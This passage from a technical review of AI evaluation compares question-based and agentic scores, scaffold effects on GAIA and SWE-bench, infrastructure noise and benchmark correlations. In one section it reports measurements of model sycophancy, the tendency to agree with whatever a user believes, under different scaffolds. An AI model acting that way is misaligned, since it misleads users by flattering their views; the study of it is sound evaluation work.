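A model can answer every question correctly and still lack a fact it needs, if nobody asked about that fact. Suppose an agent has to fetch a mug, and the questions cover only where the agent is and what it is holding. The agent is in the kitchen with empty hands, and it has seen the mug either on the desk or on the shelf. The correct answers are the same in both cases, but the agent should go to a different place in each. A wrong choice wouldn't show that the model had failed to use what it knew, because the answers don't determine where to go.

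Li and colleagues turn this into a test of the questions themselves, which doesn't involve a model at all. Take the set *S* of all states that have the same correct answers, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of correct actions in state *s*. The questions are sufficient for *S* if

⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *s* in *S*

In words, at least one action must be correct in every state that has those answers. The two mug states fail this condition. They would meet it if the evaluator also asked where the agent had last seen the mug, because they would then have different answers and fall into separate groups.

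Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough. If the correct actions in three states are {wait, search}, {search, ask} and {ask, wait}, every pair of states has a correct action in common, but no action is correct in all three.

An evaluator can rarely list every state a real task might produce, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 states that pass. Each has a list of four rules, and the model must apply the first whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The history establishes eight facts, four of which decide which rule applies, and the questions cover all four.

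JEV read those facts almost perfectly. Given the facts without the history, it chose the right action every time. Given only the history, it was right 79.1% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 96.8%, while adding irrelevant facts lowered it to 75.1%. JEV could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed to do both at once. When it failed, it usually skipped to a later rule that also applied, or acted on a fact that no rule mentioned.

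Not every model has this weakness. Gemma was right 99.1% of the time when working from the history. GPT-6.1 was right 92.8% of the time, and in 60 of its 86 errors it had misread at least one of the four facts, so its problem was mostly in reading the facts.

On the original states, supplying the correct answers helped much less, adding about 3 to 7 points for most of the fast systems. In the household game, JEV gained 5.3 points from a list of the facts a planner would need, but 16.3 points from being told the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or heating it. When it had to name the sub-goal itself, it was right only 67% of the time. In 41% of its errors in the game, it had the facts right but the sub-goal wrong, which looks more like poor planning than a failure to act on what it knew. In another 37%, it had both right but still chose the wrong action.

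In all of these tests, "acting" meant choosing one option from a list. The model didn't have to write a command, use a tool or handle the consequences of its choice. Some of the drop in performance that seems to come from acting may therefore come from having to combine facts, and a harder question could also reveal that drop.

### What reasoning changes

If a model struggles to combine facts, reasoning before it acts should help. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a small grid where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers compared the moves it made when forced to answer immediately with those it made after reasoning.

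They estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations, and they inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made. The *belief-action gap* is the value that a move gives up, judged by those beliefs and values:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

For example, suppose that under the model's beliefs, moving right has a 90% chance of leading somewhere worth 1 and a 10% chance of somewhere worth 0, while moving up is certain to be worth 0.2. Moving right has an expected value of 0.9, so moving up falls short by a gap of 0.7.

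Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but apparently not by making the model's representation of the grid more accurate. In states the decoder hadn't seen before, Okcu and colleagues could identify the model's exact position from its activations 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% afterwards. When they also questioned the model during its reasoning, 82.8% of its answers were correct before it settled on a move and 83.0% were correct after. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, and an answer about the current state changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those cases.

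The model's written reasoning seems to drive its choice. Okcu and colleagues gave the model a prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another. The model put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 13% to 17% on the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

The size of the reduction is less certain. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. With four moves to choose from, the fitted values predicted the model's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. A gap calculated from such poorly fitting values is a rough measure, and it may have shrunk partly because the later moves were easier to fit. The result also comes from one model on one grid.

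Reasoning doesn't reliably close a different gap, between the tools a model says a task needs and the tools it calls. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked models which tools a task needed, which the paper calls "knowing", then let them do the task and recorded which tools they called. The test includes 398 tasks that need no tool, such as translating or summarizing a text. For these, a model gets two scores, the share of tasks for which it named no tool and the share for which it called none.

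| Model | Named no tool | Called no tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 39.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 40.0% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 24.6% | 18.9% |

On at least 35% of these tasks, GPT-5 called a tool after judging that the task needed none. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged better but acted worse, so the gap between its judgments and its actions grew from 6 points to 30. Qwen3.5's gap didn't change. Qwen3-235B without reasoning did the opposite of GPT-5, naming a tool for nearly every task but often calling none. Perhaps asking a model which tools a task needs implies that the task needs some. An unnecessary call is also a mild failure, since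 Qwen3-Max called tools on 81% of these tasks and still passed 96% of them.

### From knowing to capability

When a model answers the questions correctly and then acts wrongly, an evaluator may want to conclude that it has the capability but failed to use it. JEV's results on the rule states are the strongest evidence for this. Adding JEV's own answers to the history gave it no information it couldn't already read, yet its accuracy rose from 79% to 97%. If a capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, a second round of questions seems a modest condition. Any user could make the same change, so it would be a mistake to treat the lower score as the limit of the model's capability.

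However, the evaluators chose which facts to ask about, and picking the relevant facts out of a long history is part of an agent's job. They also had a program apply the rules to JEV's answers, which raised accuracy to 99.6%, but the program was then performing the step at which JEV was unreliable. The questions are also weaker evidence for broader claims. A model's ability to say what Olivia believes about the laptop, for example, doesn't show that it could deceive her.

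Evidence from a model's activations is weaker still, because information that researchers can decode may not influence what the model does. Okcu and colleagues could predict from certain activations how settled a decision was. But when they adjusted those activations to steer the model towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random adjustment.

A model's knowledge is reasonable evidence of capability when the answers to the questions determine the correct action, the model chooses correctly from those answers alone, and a change that adds no new information removes the failure. JEV meets these conditions on the rule states. Three of the other fast systems, Clef, Qwen3.5-9B and Kev-9B, also read the facts almost perfectly, but they chose correctly only 71% to 87% of the time when given only the facts, so they can't reliably apply the rules. In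 the household game, even JEV doesn't meet the conditions, because it often can't name the sub-goal.

Wrong answers don't prove that a capability is missing, either. The six most accurate systems that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested chose a correct action in 62% to 70% of the states where they had got a fact wrong. When GPT-5 acted as an agent, it passed most of the false-belief items that it had failed when they were posed as questions. Some of these successes may be luck, but in other cases the model may not have needed the fact it got wrong.

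## Experiments that change only the scaffold

The program that added JEV's own answers to its history was a very simple scaffold, and it raised accuracy without changing the model. Full agent scaffolds differ in many more ways, so one model can have several agentic scores on the same tasks. An evaluator who subtracts a question score from an agentic score measures the effect of acting with one particular scaffold.

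### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Its questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Each model was to attempt every question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

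One scaffold was ReAct, the loop from the belief tasks. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges whether the answer is correct and in the required format. It can also send the answer back. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt, with no rater.

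A software fault ended some of the Claude runs early. The Level 2 scores in the table exclude those runs. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold when those runs count as failures.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap with faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 points | 20.2 points |
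| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |

The top-scoring model differs between the scaffolds. Opus scores 21 points below GPT-5.5 with ReAct and 6 points above it with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, but that 6-point lead could be due to chance and disappears if the faulty runs count as failures.

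The choice of scaffold could even affect whether agentic framing appears to raise or lower a model's score. Suppose Opus scored 70% on a question version of these tasks. Agentic framing would then appear to lower its score by 14 points with ReAct and raise it by 14 points with the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

GPT-5.5's gap may be entirely noise. The gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so random variation alone would make it positive even if the scaffolds were equally good. None of the three pairwise differences for GPT-5.5 was significant.

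### What the 28 points include

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On Level 1, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all, and Starace rejected the prediction.

However, the ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did badly only with ReAct, so its gap of 28 points may come more from the browser than from the loop. Switching between the two scaffolds with the same tools changed Opus's score by about 1 point, Sonnet's by 3.5, GPT-5.5's by 4 and Haiku's by 26. Haiku may have needed the rater to catch its wrong or badly formatted answers.

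Within the Claude family, the comparison with matched tools supports the prediction that Starace rejected. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is one of the strongest models in the study but scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, the opposite of Haiku's result. Both differences are larger than chance would explain, so a scaffold that is better for one model can be worse for another even when the tools are the same.

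The software fault makes the size of Opus's gap uncertain. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the evaluation software didn't recognize, but only with the two scaffolds that had the search tool. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 planner-actor-rater runs to this fault. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, but leaving them out is probably too generous, because the fault tended to occur in long runs, after the software had trimmed their records. Long runs are often attempts at hard questions. If half of the 43 would have succeeded, the gap would be about 22 points.

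Starace had also planned to turn on the models' extended reasoning but left the setting alone to control costs, and treats reasoning as off throughout. Writing a plan may partly substitute for reasoning, so the planning scaffolds might help less with reasoning on. Some models may also have reasoned anyway. GPT-5 does so by default, and if GPT-5.5 does too, it had less to gain from a separate planning step than the Claude models did.

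### Coding frameworks that converge

On software tasks, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less with each new model. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. Some of the agents used the same Claude model in different scaffolds.

| Model | Higher score | Lower score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
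| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands, 53.0% | SWE-agent, 33.6% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenHands, 70.4% | SWE-agent, 66.6% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonar, 79.2% | OpenHands, 78.3% | 0.9 points |

The gap also shrinks when measured as an odds ratio, from 2.2 to 1.2 to 1.1, so the narrowing isn't just a result of scores approaching a ceiling.

The frameworks' instructions may explain this. SWE-agent's prompt is about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' is 5,602 and prescribes a workflow of exploring, testing, editing and verifying. Claude 4 Sonnet took 18 testing actions per run with the short prompt and 20 with the long one. Detailed instructions help mainly when a model wouldn't otherwise test its work.

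The trend is weaker than it looks from the three numbers. The last comparison uses a different pair of frameworks from the first two. A third agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, from the company EPAM, scored 76.8%, and including it widens the middle gap from 3.8 points to 10.2. The scores come from single runs that developers submitted to a public leaderboard at different times, so the frameworks may have improved along with the models. Developers may also not submit frameworks that score badly.

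Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters much more than the framework, partly because agents with the same model tend to solve the same tasks. Two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same result on 71% of tasks, and two with Opus 4.5 on 93%. If the agents' successes were unrelated, their overall scores would lead to agreement on about 49% and 67% of tasks, so both pairs agreed more than chance predicts, and the Opus 4.5 pair did so by a wider margin. Agents with the same framework but different models agreed on only 47% to 88%.

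But that comparison makes the choice of model look more important, because the models differ far more in quality than the frameworks do. SWE-agent's models range from Claude 3 Opus, which solved 15.1% of the tasks, to Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved 66.6%. Two agents with those scores can agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, whatever their framework. The difference between two current models would be much smaller.

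### Why the two studies seem to clash

Opus's scores change little between scaffolds that have the same tools. Opus 4.7 moved by about 1 point between two GAIA scaffolds, and Opus 4.5 by 0.9 points between two coding frameworks. Differences in tools therefore explain most of why Opus appears very sensitive to its scaffold on GAIA and hardly sensitive on SWE-bench. In both studies, the large gaps between scaffolds with similar tools occurred in weaker Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

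Model family may explain some of the remaining difference. All three comparisons in the coding trend use Claude models, but the same data include two agents that use Kimi K2. Kimi K2 solved 65.4% of the tasks with OpenHands and 53.4% with CodeSweep. This 12-point gap is close to Gemini's 11-point gap on GAIA, so the convergence may not extend to other model families.

Starace also proposes that model family matters, because the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The evidence for this is weaker because the tools changed along with the scaffold. The search tool also differed slightly across models, since it used each provider's own search service where one was available. Claude's larger gain might reflect a good search service or trouble with the browser.

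The type of task could matter too. An agent fixing a bug usually has everything it needs in the project's files, while an agent answering a GAIA question often has to search the web, which makes its search tools more important. But gaps can be large on coding tasks too. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Measuring how much the task type contributes would require running the same models and scaffolds on both kinds of task.

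### A scaffold that removed the answer options

A scaffold can also change the question that a model receives. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct answers with three scaffolds in 60,112 evaluations of six models. The study used four safety tests. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and the third tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

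Two of the scaffolds barely changed the overall share of safe answers. A ReAct loop with a few simple tools lowered it from 75.9% to 75.1%, and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticized the first one's answer lowered it to 75.0%. Both changes were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share to 68.6%. In this scaffold, the model splits a question into smaller ones, a separate worker (another call to the same model) answers each one, and a final call combines the answers. Most of the test questions were multiple-choice, but the model usually left out the answer options when it split them. In a sample of 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the prompts used for splitting, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to workers. The workers were answering open-ended questions, and the final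 call had to turn their answers into a choice.

To test whether the missing options caused the loss, Gringras gave them back to the workers on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, with an instruction to consider them. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of what it had lost, DeepSeek V3.2 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The missing options therefore probably caused much of the loss for some models, though the added instruction may also have contributed to the recovery.

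### The effect of the question's format

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 questions. It used five of the models and added MMLU, a general knowledge exam, as a test of capability. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
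| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI, where the difference could easily be chance. Some of the change may come from the scoring rather than the format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a language model graded the open-ended ones.

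The format also changed the ranking. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 57.1% to 42.1% when the answers were multiple-choice, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% when they were open-ended.

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, yet open-ended answers scored higher on both tests. So the drop can't simply come from open-ended questions being harder. More likely, something is lost when the model splits up a question or converts the workers' answers back into a choice.

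Most of this evidence concerns safety, and it may not carry over to capability. On MMLU the format effect had the opposite sign, with every model scoring 7 to 11 points lower on the open-ended version. That test had only 50 questions, and a few referred to options that the open-ended version didn't show. Without those questions, the difference for direct answers falls from 8.8 points to 6.0. The main scaffold experiment didn't include MMLU, so these results don't show how map-reduce would affect a capability score.

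### Averages that hide opposite effects

Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's sycophancy score by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average score changed by only 0.4 points, so an evaluator who saw only the average would miss both changes.

The way each model splits the questions may explain this. A sycophancy question includes a description of the user, such as their political views, which the model may or may not pass on to the workers. Opus mentioned the user's views or values in 50% of its splits, and Llama 4 in 26%.

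| Model | Direct | Map-reduce, views left out | Map-reduce, views passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Llama 4 was much less sycophantic than usual when the workers didn't learn the user's views, and about the same when they did. Opus was about the same when the workers didn't learn the views, and much more sycophantic when they did. Opus also passed the views on twice as often as Llama 4, which is a plausible explanation for why it did worse overall. But Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the questions on which a model passes the views on may differ from the rest in other ways.

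The critic scaffold also had larger effects on individual models and benchmarks than on average. It lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. On BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic is prompted to look for bias, which may push the model towards answering that it can't tell even when it can. Someone using BBQ to measure reading comprehension would record a large loss of capability.

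### One scaffold for every test

If each test has its own scaffold, differences between test scores partly reflect differences between scaffolds. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent tests into one shared scaffold and ran 15 models on them. Some of the new scores were very different from the published ones. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, reversing their order. But the original scores came from earlier publications rather than reruns, so other differences in the setup may have contributed.

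The paper also compares two scaffolds on a single question, using the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), the same tools and the live web. The question asks who runs the school once attended by the coach of the United States women's football team. In the test's original scaffold, the model found the coach's name, stopped after three of its 20 allowed steps and answered that it didn't know. In the shared scaffold, it continued and found the answer. The original prompt included the exact words for giving up but no example of a search with several steps. The shared scaffold's prompt included such an example and an instruction to try something else after an error. One question can't show how often this happens, but in this case the original scaffold's score would understate what the model could do.

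The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by Kapoor and colleagues (2026), compares general-purpose scaffolds with ones built for particular tests. The choice of scaffold can substantially affect measured performance, according to Zhu and colleagues' summary of its results. Evaluators disagree about whether to standardize scaffolds in response.

### What the scaffold runs on

Two runs with the same scaffold can still differ in the websites and computers the agent uses. UniACE compared runs on the live web with runs on saved copies of the relevant pages, keeping the scaffold fixed. With saved pages, GPT-4o-mini's score on a research test rose from 30.6% to 68.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 26.3% to 33.3%, widening the gap from 4 points to 35. On a web-search test, saved pages instead cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Qwen3-30B from 47 points to 20.

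Live pages can be blocked, out of date or full of advertisements, so a failure to find an answer there may not reflect the model's ability. But the saved pages also made the tasks easier, because Zhu and colleagues collected them from the tests' own reference sources and checked them by hand. Qwen3-30B read about 127,000 tokens per task on the live web and 17,000 with the saved pages.

Even the amount of memory available to an agent can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same Claude model and harness throughout on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that write and run programs. Each task has a recommended amount of processing power and memory. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than when the system strictly enforced the recommendations and shut down any task that exceeded them.

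Most of that gain came because more memory let the agent install large packages and run demanding tests that had been impossible before, not because fewer runs crashed. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success rates hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points.

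On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory raised its score by only 1.54 points, so hardware is unlikely to explain the 19.4-point gap between frameworks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could easily explain the 0.9-point gap for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the two setups are known to match.

Memory limits can also favour one AI model over another. On a Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing standard data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they write any code for the task. Others write the mathematics in plain Python, which needs very little memory. Both approaches can work under a generous limit.

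## Correlations between question benchmarks and agent benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far compared versions of the same task. Evaluators seldom have matched versions and usually rely on leaderboards, which list many models' scores on unrelated benchmarks (standard tests), some made of questions and some of agent tasks. They can use these scores to check whether the cheaper question tests predict how well models do as agents.

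### One component for almost every test

Researchers often summarize such scores with *principal component analysis*. Suppose a school has every pupil's marks in ten subjects. The first component is the weighted sum of marks that varies most from pupil to pupil. If pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, all the weights will be positive and the sum will work like an overall grade. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. It might have positive weights for languages and negative weights for sciences, and so distinguish pupils who have the same overall grade but different strengths.

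Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied this method to AI models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and a mock maths competition had a weight of 0.28. SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, had a weight of 0.23, and GSO-Bench, where they make software run faster, had a weight of 0.22.

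Models that answer science questions well also tend to be good at fixing bugs. Epoch AI gives two possible reasons. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or companies may be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way, so a strong first principal component doesn't show that answering and acting draw on a single ability.

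### A second component that looks agentic

The second component is more relevant to framing. Seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its weight.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
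| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |

A model with a high value on this component does better at the agentic tasks, and worse at vision and maths, than its overall level would suggest. To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Epoch AI compared the components with those of random data of the same shape. The first was much larger than its random counterpart, the second was borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise. Even the borderline result may overstate the evidence for the second component, because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from similar cases, which can strengthen existing patterns.

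The component also separates models by company. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. This would be unexpected if the component measured the effect of having to act, because on the matched belief tasks GPT-5's score did not drop measurably when it had to act, while the two strongest Claude models each lost more than 30 points.

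A different collection of scores also produces a different second component. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. They too found one general component and a second with mostly Claude models at one end. But the benchmarks at the Claude end test coding and long documents, while agentic web search and competition maths are both at the other end. In Epoch AI's data, agentic tasks and maths are at opposite ends. If the second component reflected a stable difference between answering and acting, web search and maths questions should be at opposite ends in both analyses.

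Researchers disagree on the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog*, which criticizes this kind of analysis, cites one study of language models that found three underlying factors and another that found only one.

Epoch AI thinks its second component reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Its follow-up, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports this. It compares each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, with its scores on versions of the index that use only software or maths benchmarks. Claude models have consistently done better at software than their general scores predict. They have done worse at maths, but the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores, so that gap may be closing.

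### How a high correlation can hide a framing effect

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* reports how closely 15 benchmarks agree on the order of models. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures compare subjects rather than question and agent benchmarks.

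If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

Correlations also do not measure any loss that all models share. A shared framing effect, *b* in the earlier logit model, lowers every score without reordering the models, so the rank correlation can still be 1.

Even a framing effect that reorders the best models can be almost invisible if the data include many weaker ones. Suppose 20 models have the same order on a question benchmark and an agent benchmark, except for the top four, whose order is reversed. The rank correlation is

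1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The top four have differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 20. The correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.98, though for the top four alone it is −1. The belief tasks have the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their rank correlation is −1 for the four stronger models and rises to 0.43 when the two Haiku models are included.

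Real collections of scores often span a wide range of models. Epoch AI gives the example of Time Horizons, the evaluator METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, which covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks are more likely to disagree with it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' collection ranges from models with only a billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and this range must explain some of the strength of their general component.

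*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by release date to see how this structure changed. On four question benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialized, but the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a change. None of the four benchmarks tested agents.

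### Predicting agent scores from questions

A more direct test is to predict a model's agent scores without running it as an agent. *PACE* does this for 14 recent models and four agent benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold. For each model, *PACE* used the other 13 to pick 100 questions from a pool of nearly 60,000 and to fit a formula that predicts an agent score from the answers. The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and ordered 84% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.81, but was only 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified.

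These are good predictions for the price, but they don't show that the questions and the agent tasks require the same skills. Of the 100 questions that best predicted SWE-bench Verified, 65 involved images, although that benchmark consists entirely of text and code. *PACE* explains that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so the visual questions distinguished between them better. The prediction therefore depends on an association between visual skill and bug fixing among existing models, and it could fail for a new coding model with poor vision. The paper also warns that errors may increase for models unlike the ones it used.

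The formula can also adjust for agent scores being generally lower than question scores, so its predictions can be accurate even if framing has a large effect.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores across their whole collection and estimated them from the rest. In the completed tables, 83.8% of model pairs were in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92.1% were when the true scores were at least five points apart. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, so they don't show how well question scores alone predict agent scores. They suggest that predictions are least reliable for models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

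The relationship can seem to disappear in a narrower group of models. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared published scores for about a dozen open or Chinese models, and most correlations between question and agent benchmarks were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

This probably understates how well question scores can predict agent scores. The MMLU scores came from base models, and the agent scores came from the finished versions. Two base models with equal knowledge could become very different agents depending on their later training. The six models also had nearly the same MMLU scores, so those scores couldn't have predicted much about how the models differed as agents.

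### Subject, age, scaffold and training

Question and agent benchmarks may disagree simply because they cover different subjects. Qin and colleagues' own benchmark asks questions about agent work, such as which next step is best after the start of an agent's attempt to fix a bug. Scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with scores on SWE-bench Verified, unlike MMLU scores, even though both sets of questions were given to base models and neither required the models to act. The comparison isn't exact, because some models from the MMLU comparison were unavailable and some questions used bugs from the same source as SWE-bench Verified. But it suggests that the subject of the questions caused much of the mismatch between MMLU and SWE-bench Verified.

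*AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual understanding that agents need, gives similar evidence. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.59 with GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions about images from many subjects) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). The paper takes this as a sign that ordinary question tests don't reliably predict agentic competence. However, the question tests also ranked models differently from each other. Qwen3.8 27B came first on GPQA Diamond and sixth on MMMU-Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifth on GPQA Diamond and second on both MMMU-Pro and *AgentVQA*. The spatial planning part of *AgentVQA* had a correlation of 0.895 with an interactive test of physical tasks across 12 models, so two tests of similar skills can correlate strongly even if only one is interactive.

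The age of a benchmark matters because developers stop running old tests on new models. An extension of Epoch AI's index, posted in 2026, replaces the single scale with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which consists mainly of older question tests. Four scales predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did. At first sight, having separate agentic and question-answering scales seems to confirm that acting and answering are different abilities.

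But the eight benchmarks that most purely define the legacy scale have no scores for models released after mid-2024. Current models' positions on that scale therefore come from the method's assumptions, so the data can't show whether the best agents are also the best at those questions. The two scales also differ in age as much as in format. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced the same four scales only after the researchers added two assumptions: a fixed partial order among groups of human test-takers, and a tendency for each new release in a model family to improve on the last.

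An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, which can change the score by 20 points or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, acknowledges that the scores it takes from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model, so some of the variation on agent benchmarks comes from the scaffolds. Epoch AI also keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This is sensible for estimating the upper end of a model's capability, but it means that a model's question score and agent score may come from different settings.

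Finally, a company may have trained its model more for one benchmark's kind of task than for the other's. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested this by giving models extra training on each benchmark's kind of task before scoring them. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems, agreed much more closely after this training. Both benchmarks consist of questions, so unequal training can make two benchmarks disagree even when neither requires the model to act.

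## How to design an evaluation that separates framing from capability

Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of framing, but an evaluator running new tests can hold most other differences fixed. The basic method is to give the same models several versions of the same problems, changing one component at a time, and compare the results on each problem.

### Define the capability first

Before writing any items, the evaluator has to decide what claim the scores should support. That claim determines which agentic demands are part of the capability being measured, and no statistical method can determine this afterwards. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a model can handle refunds. Finding the order and the refund policy is part of the job if the model will work alone in the shop's database, but an auxiliary demand if staff will always paste them into the prompt.

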